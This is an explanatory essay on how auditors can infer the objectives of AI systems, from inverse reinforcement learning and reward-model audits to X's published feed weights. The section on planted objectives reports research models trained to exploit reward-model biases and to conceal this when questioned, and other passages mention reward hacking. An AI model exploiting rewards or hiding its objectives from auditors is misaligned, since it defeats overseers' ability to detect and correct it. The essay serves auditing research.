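So far the observer has known how well the system pursues its objective. Without that knowledge, the objective is much harder to work out. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Other information can help. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies can infer that he has probably made a mistake.

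A feed can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose w2 is 5, so post A should rank above post B, with scores of 0.25 and 0.20. If the platform predicts a 0.05 chance of a reply to B when the true chance is 0.03, B's score rises to 0.30 and B comes first. An observer who assumes that the predictions are accurate will conclude that w2 is above 7.5.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem extends. They describe an agent as a reward function R plus a planner p, a procedure that turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the result, p(R) = π. Any reward can explain any policy if it has the right planner. For instance, all of these fit whatever the agent does:

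- The reward is zero, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

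Scientists often resolve this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. A program that contains the agent's true reward and planner needs little extra code to compute the agent's behaviour, so the shortest description of the behaviour can't be much longer than that program. The three explanations above add only a few lines to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the true planner also adds very little, so a person's real goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

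A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to describe their biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support the claim that a realistic account is longer with examples and call it a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

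Observing an agent in more environments may not help, because the agent can make mistakes in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake or a plausible goal, and that these cannot come from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often make the same ones.

The result is less of an obstacle for some machines than for people. An auditor who knows that a feed sorts posts by score already knows most of its planner, and can check the feed's predictions against what users did. A trained neural network may have no separate sorting step like this. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could be good at going right or bad at looking for coins. Its skill at dodging obstacles supports the first explanation only if we assume that an agent with those skills could also have reached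 the coin.

Even a correct inference may not recover the reward used in training. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but behaved as if it had been rewarded for going right. For a trained language model, inverse reinforcement learning can at best find a reward that describes the policy, and its priorities may differ from those of the reward model used in training. An auditor who wants to know what the developers rewarded needs access to the reward model or the training records.

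### How much does an auditor need to know?

Auditors can reply that they seldom need the exact reward. To check that a reply counts for no more than ten likes, it is enough to know that it counts for between 6 and 7.5 likes. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that uncertainty about a reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. Most of the data they studied is enough to find the best policy in the environment where the observer collected it. Comparisons by a perfect rater are an exception when actions have uncertain results. For example, knowing that arriving is better than staying parked, and that staying parked is better than crashing, does not show how much risk of crashing is worth taking.

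An auditor who can vary the environment can learn much more. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. The agent then chooses between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Knox and colleagues used a similar method to find the crash risk at which setting off was no better than staying parked.

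The procedure needs few experiments because each one tests many states at once. With 1,000 states, about 10 experiments would find the best state, another 10 the worst, and 7 more would estimate the rewards of all the others to within 0.01. But the agent has to act optimally, and the experimenter needs more control than any auditor has over a real system. Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic and also test an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even their best estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible.

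Cao and colleagues get a stronger result for agents that make noisy choices. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. Observing the agent again in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, is typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The observer has to know how noisy the agent's choices are and that its reward is the same both times.

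Small errors can also grow large if the environments are too similar. In the driving example, suppose the auditor tests a car trained on X at crash risks of 1% and 2%, and uses its choices to estimate the average reward for overtaking. The averages are 4.9 and −0.2, so a crash must be worth 510 less than an early arrival. An error of 0.1 in one average would shift that figure by 10. With crash risks of 1% and 10%, the same error would shift it by only about 1.

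An auditor can sometimes measure outcomes without examining the reward. Obermeyer and colleagues could have found the racial gap in the hospital algorithm's scores without knowing what it predicted, although knowing the target helped them explain the gap and propose a remedy. Outcomes can establish whether a system is doing harm now, which is often the most urgent question, but they are a much weaker guide to what it will do to people or in places that the records don't cover.

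Recent research has not solved this problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the fact that many rewards explain the same demonstrations and may lead to different policies in new environments. It uses centroids, which are average points of a set, to choose a reward. An average may be sensible for a robot that has to act on incomplete information, but it could mislead an auditor. The average of a reward that penalises crashes and one that ignores them would suggest a moderate penalty that is in neither reward.

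Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives a way to measure the distance between two reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. If the distance is small, policies trained on the two functions earn similar total reward, even in a new environment where actions have different effects. This supports the idea that an approximate reward can be good enough. But calculating the distance requires both reward functions, and nobody can tell from behaviour in dry weather that X and Y are far apart.

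Systems may also meet situations in which nobody has seen them act. De Font-Reaulx points out that he has never had a chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone could guess it from his wish to stay healthy. He argues that machines could learn unobserved human values in the same way, by working out what a person's known values imply. Auditors can't safely apply this method to AI systems, because the values in a reward function need not be connected as human values are. A feed's reward function might lower the score of posts that recommend one dangerous diet but have no term for other dangerous diets.

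Auditors can still use the theory to plan tests. They can write down two objectives that fit everything they have seen, work out where the two would lead to different behaviour, and test the system there. For the cars, a day on an icy track would be enough. For the feed, auditors could look for readers who get answers by email and so reply without coming back to the app. This works only for differences that somebody has thought of, and only if auditors can create or find the right conditions.

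## What can an auditor find with access to the reward model or the training run?

An auditor who has the reward function itself can tell cars X and Y apart without an icy track, by entering a crash into each function. X's function returns −500 and Y's returns 4.9. An auditor can query a learned reward model in the same way, but it gives a score without a reason, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Exhaustive token search can cover every possible answer only when answers are one word long. Other methods examine the inside of the reward model or use more of the company's material, such as its preference data, copies of the model saved during training, and the finished model's parameters.

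### Heat maps of a learned reward

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) was an early attempt to apply tools for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. Most earlier work of this kind had studied policies. But when a trained agent fails, an auditor often can't tell from its behaviour whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to find a good policy. An objective may also be simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that the driver will reach the airport without knowing the route.

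Their main tool was saliency, which produces a heat map of how much the reward would change if each part of the input changed slightly. They tried it on a simple game in which an agent has to reach a goal square, placed at random in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict the reward from pictures of the game before and after each move. The reward was 1 for landing on the goal and 0 otherwise.

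An agent that reaches the goal covers it, so only the earlier picture shows where the goal was. But the heat maps showed that the network relied mostly on the later picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if a goal was visible anywhere and 1 if none was. To check, they created pictures the game would never produce. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it gave a reward close to 0 just as the agent reached the first.

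They then built a version of the game with a goal in both corners. The network's scores were badly wrong: about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else. But an agent trained on those scores did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still scored highest. The heat maps had shown a real flaw, but it was harmless in this game. In a game with an object that makes the goals vanish, the same flaw would be disastrous, because the agent would go to the object.

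The video game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network relied on the score display instead of the gameplay, and its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. Even so, an agent trained on the noisier predictions earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, while an agent trained with the display present earned only 41% as much.

Saliency can mislead in this way because it treats every change in the reward as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a hundred doesn't change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change it a lot, even if the numbers barely move. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their tools may miss problems, so a heat map that shows none could give engineers false confidence.

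### Testing for biases in language reward models

An auditor with access to a language reward model can measure how its score changes with particular properties of an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. It found that problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them, and it identified new biases related to the styles of particular language models and to the order of the answers. A simple adjustment inside the network reduced some biases but not others. Tests like these measure only the biases an auditor thinks to test for.

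*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates its own hypotheses about a reward model's biases. It proposed explanations for how one model had scored 50 pairs of answers, tested these explanations with altered answers, and combined those that passed into six possible biases. These included needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. When the researchers used the biases to create extra training data for three reward models, all three improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their general ability. This is some evidence that the biases were real, but a sample of 50 pairs would more likely than not contain no example of a bias that affects one pair in a hundred.

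### Do labelled scores measure what their labels say?

A developer can try to make a reward model readable by building it from labelled parts. ArmoRM, the reward model in the politeness experiments by Murthy and colleagues, gives each answer 19 scores with names such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "honesty". A small network weights the scores based on the prompt, and the weighted sum is the reward.

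An audit of these labels exists only as a forum post. The forum's automatic moderation rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so its figures need independent checking. The author measured how often each of the 19 scores was higher for the answer people preferred, and counted 65% as a pass. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only the readability score passed, at 71%. The safety score reached 52% and the helpfulness score 43%. On RewardBench, where many pairs isolate a single quality, 17 of the 19 passed and the safety score reached 85%. On NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, the post reports that all but the readability score passed.

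The counts of 1 and 18 exaggerate the difference between the two datasets. According to the post, only one score beat chance on HH-RLHF, but the depth score was right 61% of the time, well above chance for 800 pairs. On HelpSteer2, at least four of the 18 scores counted as passing were below 65%, so the author seems to have applied a looser standard there.

A score can also measure its label accurately and still fail to predict which answer people preferred. When an HH-RLHF rater picks a refusal as the less harmful answer, an accurate helpfulness score will often be higher for the other answer. HelpSteer2 pairs were therefore selected so that the two answers differed mainly in one quality.

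| Score | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, all pairs | HelpSteer2, pairs differing mainly in that quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

The verbosity label looks accurate, but the helpfulness label is more doubtful. On the pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, the safety and harmlessness scores ranked the more helpful answer higher 71% of the time, more often than the helpfulness score did. An auditor who sees a high safety score can't be sure that safety raised it. A company that increased the weight on one label would probably also reward several others.

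### Extracting principles from preference data

An auditor with the preference data can look for priorities before any reward model has learned them. Inverse constitutional AI, a method developed by Findeis and colleagues, infers a list of written principles from people's choices. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) describes the steps. A language model compares a chosen answer with a rejected one and suggests principles that could explain the choice. A program then groups similar suggestions from all the pairs, picks one at random from each group, and filters the results into a final list.

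The first step is the weak point because a single pair can support many explanations. Suppose a rater prefers a cake recipe that is short, friendly and in grams. The language model might suggest brevity, warmth or metric units, and only other pairs could show which mattered. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* points out that the random pick can select a very specific principle that misrepresents its whole group. Its tests include artificial data in which the researchers know the principle behind each choice. This lets them check whether the method recovers that principle, which they can't do with real preference data.

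*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) warns that people can easily read too much into the finished list of principles. Different language models may find different principles in the same data, and may interpret the same principle differently. The language model that applies the list also decides which principles matter in a given case and what to do when they conflict. If the list contains "be brief" and "be thorough", how much brevity to give up for thoroughness is hidden in that model. The list may make each priority readable but leave out the trade-offs between them, which an auditor most needs to know.

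*UNMASK* (2026) instead looks for features of the text that predict which answer is preferred. It analyzed RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences, without specifying the features in advance. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal was the strongest predictor of a preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. In the mathematics questions, a teacher-like opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did, and in the factual questions, formatted headings predicted it. The test involved no reward model, so these patterns describe only the data. A network trained on such data might learn to reward headings, or it might learn to reward whatever made the answers with headings better.

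### Reconstructing an objective from saved checkpoints

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to recover both the priorities and their weights. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward signal and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It approximates the reward for answer y to prompt x as a weighted sum,

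r(x,y) ≈ w1·r1(x,y) + … + wk·rk(x,y),

where each of r1 to rk is an objective in plain words, such as "increase response length". A language model acting as a judge scores each answer on each objective. The weights are positive, so a priority that falls during training appears as its opposite.

The method adds one objective at a time:

1. It takes 100 prompts at random and keeps the 25 for which the objectives found so far explain the reward worst, on average across the checkpoints.
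2. It shows another language model how the answers to these prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and has it propose objectives that could explain the changes.
3. It keeps the proposal that most reduces the remaining error.
4. It checks that other judges give similar scores for that objective, and that the average score follows a predictable curve over training. If either check fails, it discards the objective.

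Suppose the only objective so far is length, and two equally long answers have rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. Length might predict 0.65 for both, leaving errors of +0.15 and −0.15. If the first answer explains how to pick a lock and the second refuses, the language model might propose "willingness to discuss illegal acts" as the next objective. Focusing on the errors keeps it from proposing length again under a different name.

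To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the weighted sum, scored it on the original reward, and divided its average score by that of the policy trained on the original reward. Obj-Disco was the only method to score above 90% in every setting, both on artificial rewards made from three known objectives and on published reward models. The tasks included summaries, dialogue and instructions, and the policies had 4 or 8 billion parameters.

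Chen and colleagues describe this as capturing more than 90% of reward behaviour, but the figure is a ratio of two policies' average rewards and doesn't measure how much of the difference between answers is explained. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the policies average 9 and 10, the ratio is 90%. Adding 10 to every reward raises it to 95% without changing the preferences between policies.

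Two studies with people gave more modest results. In the first, 16 participants saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on a simpler method's objectives and 20.6% for the model before this training. In the second, 20 participants saw example answers and chose which of four objectives they illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and 25.5% with random examples, where guessing would give 25%. Both differences are statistically significant, but even with Obj-Disco's examples, participants chose the wrong objective most of the time.

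Obj-Disco also found differences between reward models that a single score would not show. With the same starting model and prompts, one Skywork reward model led the policy to refuse unethical requests, while a smaller Skywork model led it to hedge and add disclaimers.

### A reward for helpfulness that also rewarded harm

In the safety case, Chen and colleagues used a published reward model for helpfulness to train a small language model on conversations that included harmful requests. In one trial, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts, an objective nobody had asked for. They ran 34 trials of each method and had a language model judge whether the objectives it found included a clearly harmful one.

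| Method | Trials that found a harmful objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from 15 objectives prepared in advance | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with prompts picked at random | 32.4% |
| Choosing from 3 objectives prepared in advance | 23.5% |
| Proposing many objectives, then filtering them | 20.6% |
| Proposing all the objectives at once | 0% |

Obj-Disco did best, but its lead over the list of 15 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). It found nothing harmful in 41% of trials, so an auditor who ran it only once could well miss the problem. If the trials are independent, five runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time. The intermediate checkpoints seemed to help, though four trials are too few to be sure. The method found harmful behaviour in three of four trials when it had all the checkpoints, and in one of four when it had only the first and last models.

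### Does a good fit identify the real objectives?

A policy trained on the named objectives behaves somewhat like the original, which is better evidence for the names than a correlation but doesn't show that they are right. Longer answers usually contain more detail, so a policy rewarded for detail will also write longer answers, and would earn a high reward even if the original reward model counted only words. The same ambiguity arises in a feed where replies and return visits always occur together.

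The trials produced different results, although all of them described the same training set-up. One gave a weight of 0.71 to informative and detailed answers, while another divided the credit between specific advice and length. One found growing permissiveness about illegal acts, while another found the objective "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", with a weight of 0.03. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different runs can produce different objectives.

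The method's internal checks are also weaker than they sound. The method holds back the last checkpoint to test the fit, but also uses that checkpoint to choose between candidate objectives, so the test isn't independent. One of the two judges that confirm an objective's meaning is the model that produced the scores. When 15 people scored answers using the written descriptions, their scores correlated with the model's at about 0.5. The judge may therefore apply a description such as "enhance clarity" differently from how a person reading the audit would understand it.

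Chen and colleagues also replaced an objective about describing illegal activity with one that discouraged it, retrained the model, and ran Obj-Disco ten more times. None of the runs found a harmful objective. If each run still had a 58.8% chance of finding one, all ten would miss about once in 7,000 attempts. The description of the objective was therefore accurate enough to guide a repair, which may be all a developer needs. It might still be wrong about the cause, because penalising illegal advice would reduce it whatever had encouraged it.

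An auditor who has the reward model can test the competing descriptions directly. To separate length from detail, the auditor can write long answers that contain almost no information and short ones that contain a lot, then compare their scores. Observers who see only behaviour have to wait for such cases or find a way to create them. Obj-Disco is probably most useful for generating hypotheses to test this way.

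### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows the full list of objectives in a real reward model, so it is hard to tell what an audit has missed. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 with an auditing game, in which one group trains an objective into a model and others try to find it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. They trained it to exploit these biases even when users wanted something else, and then to hide this when questioned.

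Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its parameters and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Because the successful teams had both the parameters and the data, the game doesn't show how much each helped. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says success relied heavily on the data.

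Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internal activity were both key to winning. But the developers had used this game while building the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

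The data may have helped so much because the researchers planted the objective partly through documents that described the biases in words, so a search could turn up a plain statement of what the model had learned. Ordinary preference data contains thousands of choices and may contain no sentence that states the priority behind them, so finding an implicit value there could be much harder. However, a value that nobody planted may come with no training to conceal it.

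### An open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data so that anyone can test an auditing method on it. They trained it on the same documents about 52 biases, then used DPO to train it to exploit those biases. They left five biases out of the DPO stage, and the model learned to exploit those more often too. This suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just separate habits.

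In the last stage, they trained the model to resist questioning. Before this, an automated interrogator could often get the model to mention the biases, but afterwards it almost never mentioned them, even when the interrogator already knew about them. Marks and colleagues had found two methods that sometimes worked on the original model. Having the model write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the replica. Negative results from questioning are therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden biases.

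Sheshadri and colleagues had more success inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, some of which people can interpret. One of the 20 most active features responded both to documents describing the biases and to the model exploiting biases as different as adding needless decimal places, recommending films and urging people to vote. But in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning was not obvious. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and ran no game with human teams. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know about the biases.

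### Keeping a record of the training run

Most of these methods work only if somebody saved material from the training run. Obj-Disco can't run without checkpoints, and the successful teams in the auditing game needed samples of the training data. If a developer keeps only the finished model, later auditors are in nearly the same position as the team that failed, except that they have the model's parameters.

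A useful record would include the preference data and instructions to raters, the exact version of the reward model, the settings for the drift penalty, regular checkpoints, and samples of answers with their scores. If the reward has several parts, the record should show each one separately. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on training with rewards that a program can check, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward rises and test results get worse, the handbook recommends first checking the parts of the reward, which is impossible if the log contains only the total.

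Chen and colleagues object that storing many copies of a very large model can be prohibitively expensive, but their own experiments used only four or five checkpoints per run. At two bytes per parameter, five copies of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 700 gigabytes, which costs little to store compared with the cost of training the model. Many developers also train only a small set of added parameters, so they need to save only those at each checkpoint.

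Preference data is harder to share because it can contain customers' private conversations. A company could give auditors supervised access to it without releasing copies. The company could also save only each checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts, instead of the checkpoint itself. The answers would take very little space and show how behaviour changed during training, but auditors could not test new prompts later.

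## What can outsiders learn about the objectives of deployed systems?

Most people who study a feed or a chatbot have no such arrangement with the company that runs it. They can read what the company publishes, experiment on what its system shows people, or rely on a law that forces the company to disclose more. X, formerly Twitter, offers unusually good evidence on all three approaches. It has published ranking code several times since 2023, outside researchers have run experiments on its feed, and the European Commission has fined it.

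### The 2023 release

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published code for its recommendation algorithm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan (2023) explained that the algorithm used a standard design, ranking tweets by a weighted sum of predictions from trained models, as in the two-post example. The code did not include the weights, because Twitter adjusted them often and stored them elsewhere. Twitter published them in a separate readme file, which it had revised by the time Narayanan wrote.

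*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. With these weights, post A in the earlier example scores 0.235 and post B scores 0.43, so B ranks first. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4. If A's author pays and B's does not, even the smallest boost raises A to 0.47 and puts it ahead. Narayanan warns that doubling a score does not double a tweet's audience, which also depends on how users react and how the system responds to them.

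Nobody outside Twitter could compute the order of a real feed. That requires predictions for a particular user, and Twitter could not release the trained models or their data without violating users' privacy. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking tweets, although these models can quietly push a tweet down the feed. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, called the release "highly redacted".

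### New code without the weights

X announced a new version on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to update it every four weeks. The new ranker is a neural network based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. According to xAI's *x-algorithm*, engineers had removed every hand-designed input feature, but the final score was still a weighted combination of predicted actions.

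Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time X withheld the weights "for security reasons". Readers could see that the score included replies, but not how much a reply counted relative to a like. Even someone who knew all four probabilities for posts A and B could not have worked out which ranked higher.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave only an impression of transparency and did not make an audit possible. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else the company changes. Narayanan had similarly argued in 2023 that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

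Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), which collects comments from German media researchers, applies this to politics. One comment argues that Musk doesn't need programmers to write his views into the code if the network has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Readers can't tell from the published code whether the network has learned this, because anything it has learned is in its model parameters.

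### The weights return

In May, X published more code, described in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, but still not the weights. *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reports that on 15 July Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matched it. A much larger release followed on 13 August. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that this one includes the weights.

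*X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, has the fullest list. Social Media Today relays the main figures from a Business Insider reporter. Neither source is official, but their numbers agree apart from rounding.

| Predicted action | Weight | Ratio to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 40 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
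| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

A reply therefore now counts as much as 10 likes, down from 27. Post B still scores higher than post A, by 0.175 to 0.15, but some other pairs switch order. Suppose one post leads by 0.20 on the chance of a like and its rival leads by 0.01 on the chance of a reply. In 2023 the rival would have ranked higher, because its lead added 0.135 to its score and the other post's lead added only 0.10. Under the new weights, the rival's lead adds only 0.05, so it ranks lower. This comparison assumes that both versions make the same predictions, which is unlikely because X replaced the predictor.

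*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author used AI to read the code, explains that the formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. It is therefore wrong to say that one report cancels out 468 likes, as many people did after the August release. If a viewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting post B, the post loses 0.234 and its total becomes negative for that viewer. Another viewer may still see it near the top.

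According to a comment in the code, the weights also account for how common each action is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a viewer has a 2% chance of liking the average post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link. With the weights of 0.5 for a like and 20 for a copied link, each action adds 0.01 to the average score. So the weights don't necessarily mean that X values a copied link as much as 40 likes.

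### Priorities outside the weights

The table of weights leaves out several other priorities. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post can rise from 5 to 20, so a reply may count as much as 40 likes. X can also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about fifteenth place.

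Another rule stops one author from filling the feed. If k posts by the same author already rank higher, the code multiplies the next one's score by

m = 0.25 + 0.75·0.5^k.

The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and later ones approach 25%. These rules protect newcomers and variety but sacrifice some predicted engagement. They are easy to read in the code, but only someone who already knows that a ranking system may include such priorities would look for them.

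X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said people can run the ranker and the scoring system outside the company, according to an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. This should help researchers test how the scoring works. But reproducing a user's feed requires both the user's history and the live predictor's parameters, which X does not appear to have released.

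| Release | Likes per reply | Could readers rank two posts if they knew the predictions? | Could they reproduce a real feed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27 | Roughly | No |
| January 2026 | Withheld | No | No |
| August 2026 | 10 (up to 40 between mutual followers) | Yes, before hidden filters | No |

There is also no public proof that X runs the code it publishes. Kumari reports that outside specialists reviewed the code before its release, but reading code doesn't show which version is on the company's servers. The check that Musk promised in July would have to compare the published code with the code on those servers. Someone would also have to repeat it, since X can change a weight at any time.

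### Does publishing weights help people game the feed?

Companies often refuse to publish weights because people could use them to manipulate the ranking. This concern has some basis. Within days of the August release, Foreground Digital was telling clients to write posts that people forward, and Social Media Today was giving brands similar advice.

What people do with the information matters, though. X presumably intended the incentive to make people write more useful posts to earn forwards, not run a thousand fake accounts that copy one another's links. The published formula gives such accounts no direct reward, because it uses predictions about a real viewer rather than a count of copies, but they could still gain indirectly if the predictor learns from their behaviour. Narayanan thinks the risk of gaming does not justify secrecy in principle, since platforms can detect manipulation and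 make their rankings harder to manipulate. He adds that Twitter had let go many of the engineers who would do this work.

The case for secrecy is stronger for spam and abuse detectors. A spammer who knows the exact cut-off can stay just below it, while honest users gain little from knowing it. X used this reasoning in August when it published the weights but kept its Grok rule-checking systems private. The risk of gaming is a reason not to publish a number, but a company can still show it to a regulator or an auditor who agrees to keep it confidential.

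### An audit from users' browsers

The 2023 formula values a reply at 27 likes, so a reader might suspect that the feed promotes quarrels. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured what Twitter's feed selected, a few weeks before the company published its code. They preregistered the study, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

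The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users did not see the ranked feed during collection, and they then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the average difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

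| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, as the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

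The row on hostility measures how far authors attacked the political side they opposed. All the differences were statistically significant, and the language model GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content showed the same general pattern. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since Twitter wants them to come back, but readers reported more of all four emotions, including anger.

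For each tweet, Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see others like it. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore introduce its own implicit value by giving disagreement lower priority.

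The audit cannot separate the effect of whose tweets were shown from the effect of their order, because the chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts the user followed, while Twitter's ranking could also recommend strangers. It also cannot show which weight caused the anger, or whether errors in the predictions did.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds in a similar way, but asked users about their general values instead of individual posts. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 X users completed a survey covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each user's ranked feed and in the feed from followed accounts on the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely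 to reach the ranked feed, apparently because people often engage with posts they disagree with. This finding doesn't show that the feed's selection changed anyone's mind.

### Experiments with and without the company

Twitter's own researchers could make a much larger comparison because the company had randomly assigned nearly 2 million daily active accounts to a control group that kept a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used this group and found that ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, but it did not establish why.

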